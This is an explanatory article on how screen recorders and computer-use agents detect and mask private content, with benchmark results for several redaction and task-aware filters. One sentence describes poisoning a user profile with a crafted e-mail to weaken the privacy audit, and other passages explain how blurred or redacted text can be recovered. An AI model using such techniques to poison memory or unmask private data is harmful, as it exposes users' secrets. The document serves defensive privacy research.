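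Computer History never includes private browsing, so a user can open a private window to keep a planned search, such as one about a medical symptom, out of the record. This helps less when an ordinary page turns out to be sensitive after it has opened. A private window also starts without the user's saved logins, so few people will want to do all their banking and e-mail in one.

A list of permitted applications and sites is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because the recorder skips anything Ana forgets to list instead of keeping a copy of it. The assistant then has less context to work with. A permitted list still can't filter within an application, so if Ana permits her email, the recorder can capture her test results along with her newsletters.

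Pause buttons require even more foresight from the user. OpenAI told Chronicle users to pause it before meetings and before viewing sensitive content. The Next Web interpreted this advice as an acknowledgement that the feature would capture things it shouldn't, and objected that it left the user to manage the risk. A person can pause before opening a bank statement, but Ana had no warning of Tom's message. She also has to remember to resume recording, and after forgetting for a few afternoons she may stop using the button.

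Pausing recording can also leave a trace. Iyamu's format marks every gap in capture longer than five minutes so that an assistant does not mistake missing time for idle time. But a controlling partner or suspicious manager who reads the record could see when the user switched recording off and ask why.

Deleting recordings afterwards works better when something sensitive appears unexpectedly. If Ana notices Tom's banner, she can clear the last ten minutes of Computer History, which also deletes the record of her bill payment. She has to do this before the assistant uses the summary in a conversation, because the conversation then keeps its own copy. Similarly, OpenAI said that deleting all chats in Atlas, the web browser it retired in August, did not delete the browser's memories, so users who wanted to start fresh had to clear both.

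A more radical approach is to record only when the user asks. In June OpenAI introduced Record & Replay, which lets a user demonstrate a task once so that Codex can turn it into a reusable skill. The user starts the recording and knows what will be on the screen, though OpenAI still advises people to keep secrets out of it. Recording on request offers some of the automation that developers hope to get from continuous capture, without an all-day record, but it can't be used to look up what someone was working on earlier in the day.

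### What automatic deletion covers

A retention limit, a fixed time after which software deletes data, caps how much an intruder can take in a single theft. With a six-hour limit, someone who copied Chronicle's screenshots once would get at most six hours of them. That would still be about 1,900 frames at Iyamu's average rate, assuming an eight-hour day.

OpenAI promised to delete screenshots older than six hours *while Chronicle is running*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Chronicle feature lets Codex read your screen, raising privacy concerns* repeats that condition, but The Next Web mentions the six-hour limit without it. Taken literally, the condition means that if Ana quit Chronicle at 5 p.m., her screenshots could stay on the disk overnight, unless macOS cleared the temporary folder first. The limit is therefore weakest when someone steals a laptop from a bag, because Chronicle is probably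 not running then.

Computer History can keep raw events for up to 48 hours, eight times as long. Kaspersky writes that the software deletes events once it has summarised them, which would usually be much sooner, while The Register put the period at 48 hours "(or more)". A limit is useful in either case because the raw events contain the exact text the user typed.

Neither design limits how long summaries are kept. At one every ten minutes, an eight-hour day produces 48 summaries, and a year of 250 working days produces 12,000. Malicious software that ran once on such a Mac would find at most two days of raw events, if the limit held, but a whole year of summaries. Deletion removes the bulky material and leaves the part that reveals the most about the person's habits, health and relationships.

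OpenAI could make summaries expire too. With a 30-day limit, the same theft would yield about 1,000 summaries instead of 12,000. Users would lose some long-term memory, but perhaps little that they need. Tarre says people can ask the feature what they were doing before a break, where a document they used earlier is, or which tasks they completed that day. A few days of history would answer most such questions. Finding routines to automate requires a longer history. Iyamu used 40 active days of capture to learn one person's routines before testing how often they came up again.

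## Detecting and masking sensitive content in screenshots

Redaction can remove a single notification from a screen the user wants to keep, whereas application lists and pause buttons work on whole applications or periods of time. Redaction takes two steps, detection and masking, and either can fail. The detector may miss a card number, or the software may cover the number with a blur that someone can reverse.

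### Three designs for a detector

One method uses OCR to extract the words in a frame and their positions, then searches the words for sensitive content. Patterns match text with a fixed format, such as an e-mail address, 16 digits that pass the check-digit test, or the prefix that a cloud provider puts on its access keys. Names have no fixed format, so the software also runs a named-entity recognition model, which labels people, places and organisations. It then paints over each match in the frame. Presidio, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, combines patterns and named-entity recognition. The method takes little compute, and a developer can usually work out why it hid a particular word. But if OCR reads a zero in a card number as the letter O, the pattern no longer matches.

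An object detector finds private areas by their appearance, without reading the text. Developers train a neural network on many screenshots with these areas boxed, and the network learns to draw such boxes on new screenshots, each with a confidence score. The detector can therefore mark a photograph or an empty form field. It may do badly on pages that look unlike its training examples, and it can confuse a friend's name with a product name in the same typeface.

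The third design gives the frame to a vision-language model with a written instruction to find private content. *ProAgentBench* (2026), a collection of recorded computer use, used a model to rate the privacy risk of each screenshot and recommend keeping, blurring or deleting it. This is the only design of the three with much chance of catching Tom's message. A named-entity model might hide the name "Tom", but it would leave the words about the biopsy. But vision-language models need the most computing power, and if the model runs on a company's server, the frame has to leave the user's computer unfiltered.

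### What the scores measure

Suppose a frame contains ten private items, and a filter marks eight areas, six of which are private. Its detection rate, the share of private items it found, is 60 per cent. Its precision, the share of its marks that were right, is 75 per cent. Making the filter more cautious usually raises its detection rate but lowers its precision, and making it less cautious usually does the reverse. With a low detection rate, a screen recorder keeps secrets in its record, and with low precision it removes things the user may want to find later.

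Researchers often score object detectors by mean average precision at 50 per cent overlap (mAP@50). A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. The evaluator then gradually lowers the confidence a box needs to be included, so the detector finds more items but usually makes more mistakes. Average precision summarises precision over that range for one category, and mAP@50 is the mean across all categories, which gives a score between 0 and 1.

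mAP@50 is an imperfect measure of privacy protection. A box over the first ten digits of a 16-digit card number overlaps the true box by 62.5 per cent, so it counts as correct even though six digits are still legible. A box three times the size of the true box counts as a miss, even though it hides the whole number. An mAP@50 of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that the filter hides three quarters of the private items.

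### Half-typed forms and the WebPII benchmark

A public collection of real screenshots would expose the people in them, so Zhao (2026), in *WEBPII*, built a synthetic one. Claude Opus 4.5 recreated 408 page layouts from shopping sites as working code, and software filled each layout with 25 sets of invented names, addresses and orders. Every piece of data had a tag in the code, which let the software calculate the exact box around it. A human reviewer had to ask for corrections to 39 per cent of the layouts. The finished collection has 44,865 images with almost a million boxes.

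In 28,653 of the images, a form is partly filled in, with "New M" in the city field, for example. Recorders capture many such moments. At the pace of Iyamu's recorder, one frame might show Ana's card number with five digits and the next with 14. A pattern for complete card numbers would match neither, yet anyone who has 14 digits and knows the check-digit rule has only ten possible numbers left to try. An object detector can cover the field as soon as it appears. Adding half-filled forms to training data of completed and empty ones raised a detector's score on unseen layouts from 0.758 to 0.825.

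Zhao trained a detector called WebRedact on the collection with all Amazon pages removed, then tested it on Amazon pages. The strongest text-based competitor combined LayoutLMv3, which accounts for where words appear on a page, with the language model GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | mAP@50 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| OCR and Presidio | 0.183 | 1.3 seconds |
| LayoutLMv3 and GPT-4o-mini | 0.357 | 2.9 seconds |
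| WebRedact | 0.753 | 20 milliseconds |
| WebRedact-Large | 0.842 | 312 milliseconds |

On the text of completed forms, WebRedact scored 0.471 against 0.357 for the best text-based method, an advantage of about a third. Its overall score of 0.753 is more than double 0.357, but that comparison overstates its advantage because the 0.753 also covers half-filled and empty forms, on which the text-based methods weren't tested, and product pictures, which they can't detect. On completed forms alone, WebRedact scored 0.663, the average of 0.855 for product pictures and 0.471 for text.

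WebRedact runs quickly on an ordinary processor. Iyamu's recorder saved roughly 2,525 frames per day. WebRedact would need less than a minute of computing time to process a day's frames, compared with about 55 minutes for OCR with Presidio and about two hours for LayoutLMv3 with GPT-4o-mini.

WebRedact also does little to distinguish private content from the rest of a page. Zhao trained it on two categories, text and pictures, and the text category includes product descriptions and order details as well as names and addresses. To justify this breadth, Zhao cites research in which the shop and date of four card purchases were enough to single out 90 per cent of 1.1 million people. But a recorder that hid everything WebRedact marks would probably hide the amount of Ana's electricity bill, which she wants to look up.

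### Secrets on a developer's screen

Negi and Beshane (2026), in *PerceptFence*, tested the text-based design on a different kind of screen, one a developer might share with an assistant while fixing a fault. Terminals, configuration files and customer-support consoles often display passwords, access keys or customer details beside the error message. Their filter, also called PerceptFence, uses only rules. It first tidies the text, for instance by converting look-alike characters to standard ones and ignoring spaces inside groups of digits. It then hides anything that matches a known format, and everything that follows a label such as "secret" on the same line.

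The researchers wrote 40 screens containing invented secrets and used Chrome to render each in 12 versions, with light and dark backgrounds, three text sizes, and with or without the compression typical of screen sharing, for a total of 480 images. The OCR program Tesseract extracted the text, each filter processed it, and a separate program checked whether it could still recover the secrets. The researchers fixed their rules before the test and kept three of the eight screen types out of development. In the table, "task words kept" is the share of harmless, useful words that survived the filter.

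| Filter | Values hidden, out of 968 | Rate | Task words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| gitleaks | 173 | 0.179 | 1.000 |
| Basic patterns | 373 | 0.385 | 0.938 |
| Presidio | 562 | 0.581 | 0.822 |
| PerceptFence | 889 | 0.918 | 0.932 |

The competing tools have narrower purposes. Gitleaks scans program code for credentials and isn't designed to find personal details. Presidio targets personal details and hid 73.3 per cent of people's names, compared with 49.2 per cent for PerceptFence. Presidio's results depend heavily on the test. In Zhao's test, which used Tesseract to extract the text, Presidio found 26.3 per cent of the marked items, partly because Zhao counted product and order details that Presidio doesn't look for.

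On the three unseen screen types, PerceptFence hid even more, 412 of 423 values, but kept only 76.3 per cent of the task words, so its good results on new screens came partly from hiding too much.

The evaluation has three important limits. The screens are synthetic, and the same two people wrote the screens, the rules and the checking program. The software has no live capture, so nobody has tested it on a moving screen with overlapping windows. The 968 values also exclude 592 of the 1,560 that the researchers planted, because OCR garbled them beyond recovery. That exclusion is fair for a pipeline that passes on OCR text and discards the picture. If the pipeline keeps the picture, a better reader might still make those values out. Counting all 592 as missed would give a rate of 57 per cent, the worst case for a recorder that stores images.

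### Vision-language models as judges

*GUIGuard-Bench* shows a large gap between noticing private content and being able to hide it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 4,080 screenshots from agents working on Android phones and Linux computers, and human annotators marked the private areas. Eight vision-language models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, then had to decide whether each screen held anything private, and find and label every private item. The table gives their average results in per cent.

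| Task | Android | PC |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the screen holds anything private | 89.0 | 63.3 |
| Find each private item | 52.9 | 13.5 |
| Find it and label its risk, type and relevance to the task | 8.8 | 0.6 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between phones and computers to denser desktop screens, which have more text and several private items close together. This is a problem for screen recorders, which mostly run on desktops.

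The detection rates look worse than they would be in use, because the scoring is strict. To count as found, an item had to match the annotators' text almost completely, and the predicted box had to overlap theirs by at least 60 per cent. A box that hid the whole item but was too large would fail. The annotators also marked minor items, such as the current time and recommended search terms, which few people would mind leaving visible. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably locate items more accurately. Even so, a model that finds an item but places the box badly will paint over the wrong part of the screen.

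A pipeline could discard any frame that a model judges to be private, instead of masking parts of it. On a typical working day that would remove a large part of the record, since most screens contain somebody's name.

### The same task without the pictures

Text benchmarks show how hard it is to detect sensitive content without the added steps of OCR and box placement. In *REDACTIONBENCH*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) assembled 200 documents, from e-mails to medical and legal papers, and marked each sensitive passage as mandatory (private in any setting) or contextual (private only in some settings). They scored 35 models with the R-Score, which adds up the share of each mandatory item that a model covers, then divides the total by the number of mandatory items plus penalties for mistakes. A model that fully covered eight of ten mandatory items and blacked out two harmless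 words would score 8 ÷ (10 + 2), or 0.67. Covering a contextual item earns nothing in most documents, but covering only part of one loses points.

The best small models, including Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in 2026, scored 0.58 and could run on a user's own computer. Large commercial models averaged 0.71 when they worked through the documents with file-editing tools. On a subset of 48 documents, the large models scored 0.81 and the pooled judgement of human volunteers scored 0.77, so the best filters can roughly match people.

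People disagreed, however, about which contextual items to hide. The 85 volunteers hid 89.4 per cent of the mandatory items and left 94.1 per cent of the harmless text visible, but they hid only 47.7 per cent of the contextual items. Some hid nearly all of these and others hardly any. No fixed list of sensitive items would satisfy both groups, which is one reason to use filters that consider the setting and the user's task.

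### The same secret in many frames

All these tests score each image separately, but a recorder usually captures the same secret many times. Suppose a password stays on Ana's screen for ten frames, and a filter has a 0.918 probability of hiding it in each one. If the misses are independent, the chance that the filter hides it in all ten is 0.918¹⁰, or about 43 per cent, which leaves a chance of about 57 per cent that the password is legible in at least one frame.

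A filter tends to repeat its mistakes on near-identical frames, so real misses are not independent. For example, PerceptFence missed nine private encryption keys, all because OCR turned the row of hyphens at the start of the key into long dashes, which the rule didn't recognise. This correlation makes a particular secret less likely to leak at all than if misses were independent. In the extreme case, where every frame gives the same result, the filter always hides 91.8 per cent of secrets and always misses the other 8.2 per cent.

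| Frames showing the secret | Chance of a legible copy, independent misses | Chance of a legible copy, identical results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 35% | 8% |
| 10 | 57% | 8% |
| 40 | 97% | 8% |

Real filters fall between the two columns. Suppose a filter always misses 6 per cent of secrets because of their format, and hides each of the rest with a probability of 97.7 per cent per frame. The average is still 0.918, but the chance of a legible copy in ten frames is about 26 per cent. Scrolling, resizing a window or switching to a dark theme raises that chance, because each changes the pixels and gives the filter another opportunity to fail. Correlated misses are also a risk, since a secret missed for a systematic reason is legible in every frame and easy for a thief to find.

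Once the filter finds a password in one frame, the recorder could search neighbouring frames for the same characters, or check the same area of the screen, and hide the password there too. The password would then leak only if the filter missed it in every frame. To do this, the recorder would have to hold back a few minutes of frames before storing them.

### False positives

On one of PerceptFence's unseen screens, a support engineer is looking at a database password called "payments-db". The filter removed that name all 50 times it appeared because it followed the word "secret". On another screen, it removed the server's address all 45 times because it mistook logins such as deploy@10.0.4.12 for e-mail addresses. An assistant reading the filtered text could not tell the engineer which database or server was at fault. Presidio also removed the server's address, along with file names and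 order numbers.

The same characters can be private on one screen and harmless on another. *Beyond Output Suppression* (2026) demonstrates this with the number 18610310518, which looks like a Chinese mobile number. When the number was part of a sum, a rule-based filter deleted it, so the model doing the sum received an incomplete expression and got the wrong answer. When the number was private, a language-model filter left it in, despite an explicit instruction to remove anything resembling personal data. Adjusting a single threshold would not have fixed both errors, because the first filter removed too much and the second too little.

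Masking reduces a model's performance even when the filter hides the right areas. Wang and colleagues gave models 970 Android screenshots and asked them where to click next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right spot in 96.5 per cent of cases on the original images and 70.6 per cent after black boxes covered the private areas. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 97.9 to 77.5 per cent. Hiding only what the task doesn't need can limit this loss. Cen and colleagues used masks of this kind to reduce profiling by up to 58 per cent, while the agent's performance fell by about 8 per cent.

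When a filter masks something by mistake, an agent that can't find a button fails at once, but a screen recorder's user may not notice until much later. If the recorder hides an invoice number in March, the user might discover this in June, when a search returns nothing and the original frame no longer exists. Keeping an unmasked copy would recreate the record that the filter was supposed to prevent.

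### Small text, hidden text and other languages

Filters that rely on OCR are less reliable on small print. In the PerceptFence test, the share of values that the filter hid fell from 93.0 to 90.5 per cent when the compressed images were shrunk to three quarters of their size and enlarged again. That drop understates the difficulty, since the count excludes values that OCR couldn't read. If the frame is stored, a stronger model may later be able to read text that Tesseract can't.

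Text partly covered by another window causes a similar problem. If Tom's banner hides the last four digits of Ana's card number, the remaining 12 don't match the pattern. Zhao's images include pop-up panels that overlap other content, and the boxes cover only the visible part of each item, so they at least give a detector partly covered items to train on. Photographs and faces contain no text to match, so pattern matching misses them, a gap that Shen and colleagues measured.

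Zhao tested only English, as did Negi and Beshane. Patterns for card numbers and e-mail addresses should work in most languages, but rules that depend on a nearby word such as "password" will fail on a German or Japanese screen, and named-entity models need training in each language. *GUIGuard-Bench* has multilingual interfaces in 52 of its 241 tasks, with languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Russian. Its main results are averages over all tasks, so they don't show how much worse detection is in Korean than in English. Ana may write to her family in one language and work in another, and a filter that handles only her work language would leave the more private messages to her family unprotected.

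### Blur, pixelation and solid boxes

Once the software finds a card number, it has to hide it. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the surrounding pixels, which spreads the information out without destroying it. In *Privacy Blur* (2025), Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues at Meta showed that an attacker can often reverse the blur produced by widely used image libraries. Their attack searches for an image that matches the blurred picture after the same blurring. The attacker needs to know the exact blurring method and its settings, which are easy to find if the recorder is open source.

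Pixelation divides the area into blocks and fills each with its average colour, which destroys information. A block of 8 by 8 pixels keeps one value out of 64. The researchers could not reverse coarse pixelation, but an attacker who wants to read text doesn't need to restore the picture. An attacker who knows the font can pixelate all ten digits and see which one matches. If each digit is 8 pixels wide and 16 high, two averages per digit remain, which may be enough to tell the digits apart. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) had already shown that neural networks could recognise blurred and pixelated content.

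A solid box removes the original pixels, but its size can still help identify the hidden text. *Story Beyond the Eye* (2022), a study of redacted names in PDF files, measured the box that each of 235,560 names would need on a given line and found 2,017 different widths. Knowing the width therefore narrows the list to about 117 names on average, and someone who also knows the person's colleagues might then be able to identify the name. Software can prevent this by making every box the same width or by extending it to the end of the line.

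For a recorder, covering private text with a black box is better than replacing it with invented text of the same kind, because the box shows that something is missing. Invented text looks neater, but if the software turns "Tom" into "Mark", the summary will state that Ana heard from Mark, and she or her assistant may later believe it.

Black boxes also preserve a model's ability to plan from a screenshot about as well as the weaker methods do. Wang and colleagues compared the plans that seven models made from masked and unmasked screenshots, scoring their similarity from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). The average was 1.97 with black boxes, 2.06 with pixelation and 1.79 with replacement text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher with pixelation (3.23) than with black boxes (2.63), though some of that advantage may come from information the pixelation failed to hide.

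Whichever masking method the software uses, it has to mask every copy of the content. Blacking out a card number in a screenshot does not protect it if the recorder has already extracted the digits through OCR or the accessibility tree and saved them in its search index.

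## Judging sensitivity by context and task

What a filter should hide depends on the context and task, not only on the type of data. An agent ordering a parcel for Ana needs to read her address on the order form, but the same address is out of place in a report she writes for her employer. *MaskClaw* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with money, in which an amount that is routine on a reimbursement form may need protection when it is a bank balance. Labeling every address and amount correctly is therefore not enough to decide which ones to cover.

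Researchers have tried to fill this gap with two kinds of filter. Filters for recorders use a person's past behaviour to infer what they would want recorded. Those built for computer-use agents identify what the current task requires and cover the rest.

### Inferring what a user would want recorded

General User Models (GUM), the system that Shaikh and colleagues built, keeps a profile of its user as a list of short statements, and it also uses the profile to filter new material. The filter, which they call an audit, works in four steps:

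1. When the user types or clicks, the software takes screenshots, and a vision-language model transcribes them and describes what the user did.
2. The software searches the profile for statements related to the new text.
3. A language model reads the text alongside those statements and answers five questions: whether the user is disclosing anything new, what type of data it is, whom it mainly concerns, who receives it, and whether the system should pass it on.
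4. If the last answer is no, the software drops the text before it can reach the profile.

Shaikh and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary computer science professor who enters his password on a bank's website. The search finds statements that he is careful with access credentials, has discussed privacy with students, and talks about money only with his spouse. The model therefore classifies the text as banking credentials being sent to an AI model, and the software blocks it. The software would allow a work e-mail about a conference because it is ordinary professional communication.

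The five questions cover most of what contextual integrity considers, but they treat the user as the person disclosing. When Tom's message appears on Ana's screen, Tom is disclosing something about himself, but the profile describes Ana's habits. If the profile records that they often discuss their health, the model may well let the message through. Tom's request not to tell anyone is also on the screen, and a capable model might take it into account, but none of the questions covers the terms on which someone shared the information.

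### What the audit let through

Shaikh and colleagues tested the audit on e-mail by having 18 people each run their last 200 messages through the system. Each person then judged ten statements from the resulting profile and skipped any that violated their privacy preferences. They skipped 7 of 180, or 3.9 per cent. One person skipped two of these and was surprised to see friends named. Another skipped three because the system had treated a phishing e-mail as evidence of that person's interests. No statement repeated a card number, phone number or address word for word.

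That rate is low, but a system that wrote 48 statements a day, the number of summaries Computer History writes in eight hours, would still produce about two unwelcome ones daily. The test had no comparison run with the audit switched off, so it can't show how many violations the audit prevented. The researchers also didn't count the harmless messages that the audit blocked.

They then ran the system on five people's screens for five days, and one participant objected to a basic assumption of the method. The system had saved inferences about sensitive topics because the audit took the fact that the participant viewed those topics and discussed them with other people as a sign that saving them was acceptable. But under contextual integrity, information that is appropriate to share with a friend may be inappropriate to keep in a permanent record, because the recipient is different. The participant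 wanted the audit to apply stricter standards than a user's behaviour implies, and wanted a way to check its decisions.

### The filter needs a profile of the person it protects

GUM had to store the fact that the professor discusses money only with his spouse before it could block his bank login. This kind of filter improves as it accumulates such facts, so it protects new users least, and by the time it works well it has built a file that a thief or a controlling partner would like to read. If a phishing e-mail can add a made-up interest to the profile, one written for the purpose might add a made-up habit of sharing, which the audit would then consult.

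The order of the steps adds to the problem, because a model has to read the screen before the software can decide whether to keep what it read. Even if the audit keeps Tom's message out of the profile, the model that transcribes the frame has already processed it. Shaikh and colleagues therefore recommend running everything on hardware the user controls.

The audit also misses the conclusions that some participants objected to, because it checks only the input. From the screens of the five participants, GUM correctly inferred that one was unhappy at work and another was struggling to fix bugs. An input filter is unlikely to block a frame showing an ordinary chat or an error message, and the sensitive information emerges only when a model combines many frames. A second audit could check each statement before the software saves it. That would catch "unhappy with their job" whichever frames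 it came from, but it would require one more model call per statement.

### Tempo's two stages

*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempo, a recorder that infers a person's long-term goals from a week of screenshots after passing them through two filters. First, an OCR model on the user's own computer extracts the text of each screenshot, and the software deletes any frame whose text matches patterns for such things as card numbers, access keys and health record identifiers. An audit based on GUM's then examines what is left. In this audit, a model assigns the material to one of seven types, such as banking credentials, health information or personal communications, names the subject and the recipient, decides whether to pass the material on given the user's past behaviour, and briefly states a reason.

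Deleting a whole frame is safer than covering part of it, because a badly placed box can leave half a number legible. Whether deletion also removes Tom's message depends on timing. If Ana has finished typing her card number when his banner appears, the software deletes the frame and the message with it. If she is still typing, the pattern won't match, and only the audit can catch the message. In the study, Tempo's models ran on Google's servers, so anything that only the audit could catch had already left the laptop.

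Nineteen people signed up to run Tempo on their own MacBooks for seven days, and 14 produced enough data to include. Most were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, and all were comfortable enough with AI to let it record their screens. Tempo processed a median of 1,498 screenshots per person. The researchers did not measure what the two filters removed, so the study offers no evidence on how well either worked.

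In a study by Sapkota and colleagues, some participants behaved differently because they were being recorded. One worked harder than usual, another suppressed distractions, and a third blocked WhatsApp entirely. A filter that learns privacy norms from a week of such behavior will learn how someone acts when watched. Other participants became less aware of the recording over time, and one forgot the system was running and asked about its privacy protections only afterwards. The researchers conclude that protections relying on the user's active attention are brittle in a system meant to run for weeks, which is a good argument for automatic filters despite their faults.

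Participants also recognised themselves in the results, and one said the goals seemed to come from someone who knew them. When the lead author used Tempo, it combined classical music videos, food orders, election news and a search for a family health-monitoring service into a goal about preserving cultural identity and easing the isolation of life abroad. None of these items matches a pattern for personal data, and each looks harmless in an audit. Sapkota and colleagues warn that the finished profile may be more sensitive than any screenshot used to build it, and recommend protecting it like a credential.

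Two features of Tempo could improve this kind of filter. Before recording starts, users answer twelve questions about their lives, including their health, finances and relationships. Participants agreed that 87 per cent of the goals inferred with those answers reflected something that mattered to them, compared with 73 per cent of the goals inferred without them. A recorder could ask about privacy in the same way, for instance whether to save messages about other people's health, instead of guessing from behaviour during the first weeks. Tempo also lets users trace each goal back through the activities behind it to the screenshots. Thirteen of the 14 participants said they could understand why the system had produced a goal with this trace, compared with six with only the screenshots. The same display could show people why the audit kept or dropped something, which the GUM participant had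 asked for.

### Showing an agent only what its task needs

When an agent has a specific task, that task gives a filter a firmer basis for its decisions than habits do. CAPED, which Shen and colleagues built for phone agents, sits between the screen and a remote model that chooses the agent's next action. Before the agent starts, a small language model on the trusted side turns the user's instruction into a list of requirements. Each names an app, a subject and a type, such as a person, an item or a date. If the user asks the agent to send Bob a beach photo, the list would include the photo in the gallery and Bob in the messaging app.

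At each step, CAPED looks up the current app and starts from a default:

- Settings, tools and games stay fully visible.
- In galleries, maps, files and financial apps, text stays visible and CAPED covers the images.
- In messaging, contacts, feeds and health apps, CAPED covers both.

It then uncovers the content that matches the list. Text becomes visible if it names the subject or is close to it in meaning, and a picture does if a vision-language model finds the subject in it. Bob's chat becomes legible, while the chats above and below it stay covered. CAPED also replaces Bob's name with the same placeholder in the instruction and on the screen, so the remote model can follow the reference without receiving the name.

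Telling the agent to be discreet would be simpler, but it would only affect what the agent does with a private message after the company running the remote model has received the screenshot. The instruction itself may also contain names and intentions that the user would rather keep private.

Shen and colleagues ran their 28 tasks under five levels of protection. They gave each planted private fact a weight of 1 for identity and preferences, 2 for private messages and signs of pregnancy, or 3 for health, financial and legal matters. The leakage score is the total weight of the facts an observer could infer, divided by the total weight of the planted facts that the task didn't require. A run that exposed a medication note (3) but hid a private message (2) and a shopping preference (1) would score 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. The scores count only runs that finished the task, so a filter can't lower the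 score by stopping the agent before it reaches anything private.

| Protection | Tasks fully completed, out of 28 | Weighted leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0.766 |
| Names and other text replaced | 24 | 0.752 |
| CAPED without the check that uncovers needed items | 21 | 0.124 |
| CAPED without the list of task requirements | 9 | 0.028 |
| Full CAPED | 25 | 0.268 |

Full CAPED cut leakage by about 65 per cent. The agent completed one more task in total than it had without protection, but it did better on some tasks and worse on others. In one Google Photos task, CAPED covered thumbnails that the agent needed to find the right picture. The two stripped-down versions leaked less, but the filter hid things the agent needed, so it finished fewer tasks.

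Leakage fell by very different amounts in different apps. In mock apps that the researchers wrote, it fell from 1.000 to 0.217. In Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos, it fell only about a fifth, from 0.433 to 0.347. Just nine tasks used these Google apps, but they are the closest to ordinary use. Real inboxes and photo grids pack the item the agent needs tightly among unrelated ones, and most of what still leaked there was other people's messages and thumbnails with financial, health or legal content.

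The agent also completed fewer tasks with CAPED on AndroidWorld, a broader, standard set of 116 phone tasks with no planted secrets. It completed 77 tasks unprotected and 64 with CAPED, a drop of about one-sixth. The researchers examined the 19 tasks that only the unprotected agent had completed. They attributed seven of the failures to CAPED and the rest to faults in the test environment or to failures that they could reverse in a rerun. CAPED rarely caused a failure by covering a needed button. More often, the altered screenshot led the agent to take a different path until it ran out of steps.

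Two design choices limit CAPED's protection. If the instruction names no particular target, as with "check my latest order", CAPED marks the requirement as open and uncovers relevant content across the whole app. Such instructions were the main source of the remaining leakage. CAPED also treats any app it has no rule for as public. Shen and colleagues chose this default to keep the agent working, and they acknowledge that it offers no guarantee for unfamiliar apps.

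### Can a model tell what a task needs?

CAPED relies on software judging necessity correctly, and *GUIGuard-Bench* can be used to check that judgement separately. Wang and colleagues collected 4,080 screenshots from 241 complete agent runs, which they call trajectories, or about 17 per run. For each private area, the annotators also noted whether the agent had to see it. Some private information belongs to the thing the agent is working on, such as the contact it is editing, and some must be consulted to choose the next step. The researchers kept whole runs because a contact's name can be incidental on one screen and necessary on the next.

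Of the labels the models had to supply, necessity was the easiest and the type of private information the hardest. That is encouraging for task-based filters, but the scoring covered only items that a model had already found, and models found only about half of the private items on Android and far fewer on PCs. A filter that judges necessity well can still miss most of the items it should judge. CAPED partly avoids this by covering everything on certain screens first and then looking for what to reveal, so a failure there tends to hide too much.

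Sparing what the task needs doesn't guarantee a working agent. Shen and colleagues cite an online test of the GUIGuard system in which agents completed far fewer tasks when the software hid everything private, and still did poorly when it took the task's needs into account. In the benchmark itself, Wang and colleagues masked a growing share of the private items and compared the plans that GUI-Owl, an open agent model, made with and without the masks. The plans diverged quickly until the masks covered about 60 per cent of the items, and more slowly after that. Light masking therefore changed the plans disproportionately, which leaves less room for a compromise between privacy and performance.

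### Learning a person's rules from corrections

Before an agent sends out a screenshot, MaskClaw decides whether to allow it, mask part of it or ask the user. The decision depends on the task, who the user is and who will receive the information. MaskClaw follows stored rules, each of which lists the circumstances in which it applies, the evidence on screen that triggers it, the recommended action, a priority and a short reason. A rule for a particular person, recipient and action overrides a general one. If no rule fits, MaskClaw falls back on cautious tests of whether the task needs the information, whether the recipient is trusted and whether the content is sensitive.

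When a user cancels an action, edits a message before sending it or rejects a decision, MaskClaw drafts a new or revised rule. It stores the rule only if the draft passes three checks. The draft must refer to a specific app, action, recipient or type of evidence, not just a keyword. It must do well on held-out test cases. And a language model must judge that an agent following it would ask for confirmation at the right moment. These rules are easier to read and correct than GUM's profile, and they probably reveal less. For example, a rule to hide diagnoses from outside recipients suggests that the user works in health care, but it doesn't reveal anything about the user's marriage.

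Zhao and colleagues tested the decisions on 832 invented screens for three fictional users: a health worker, an online seller and an office worker. Retrieving stored rules raised the share of correct decisions from 53.3 to 71.7 per cent, which still left more than a quarter wrong. Without the rules, the system did barely better than a program that always masked, which would have scored 52.6 per cent because masking was the expected answer in 438 of the 832 cases.

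The learning was tested in five scenarios, including a large money transfer, an iCloud storage cleanup and a change to app permissions. The corrections in each were written in advance, so the test didn't measure how well the method learns from real people, who contradict themselves, make exceptions and click "cancel" because they are in a hurry.

### A recorder has no task

Passive recording has no task by which to judge whether a detail is necessary. The user may not ask a question that requires the amount of Ana's bill or Tom's message until a week later, or may never ask one.

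This limits what developers of recorders can learn from the results for agents. CAPED can run without a specific target in two ways, and neither suits a recorder. With no requirements at all, it resembles the version that leaked only 0.028 and finished nine of 28 tasks. A recorder wouldn't get stuck as an agent does, but its record would contain no chats, contacts or feeds. If a recorder instead treated every app as an open requirement, CAPED would uncover nearly everything, all day. The 0.268 figure applies to agents with definite instructions, so quoting it for a recorder would be misleading. CAPED's default for unknown apps would also do more harm in a recorder, which captures every application and site its user opens.

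MaskClaw's third option, asking the user, doesn't scale to continuous capture either. Asking was the right answer in 80 of its 832 test cases, or 9.6 per cent. At Iyamu's average of 2,525 frames a day, that rate would produce about 240 questions daily. Ordinary days contain fewer sensitive moments than a benchmark designed around them, but even about 24 questions a day would soon have people clicking "allow" without reading.

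Task-based filtering fits better when the user asks a question, because the assistant then has a task. If Ana asks whether she paid the electricity company, a filter could pass on the payee, date and amount and withhold Tom's news from the same ten minutes. This would reduce what reaches the model and the company running it, but the stored record would still hold everything, and malware, a partner or a court could find it.

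For deciding what to store, that leaves filters based on the user's norms, and the evidence for them is thin. GUM reports an e-mail test with no comparison run, and Tempo reports no measurement of its filters. As a substitute for a task, a developer could have users state in advance what the record is for, such as finding work documents and checking bills. The software could then judge each frame against that purpose, much as CAPED judges it against an instruction. A narrower purpose would let the software leave out more, but the assistant would more often be unable to answer unforeseen questions.

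## Processing on the device or on a server

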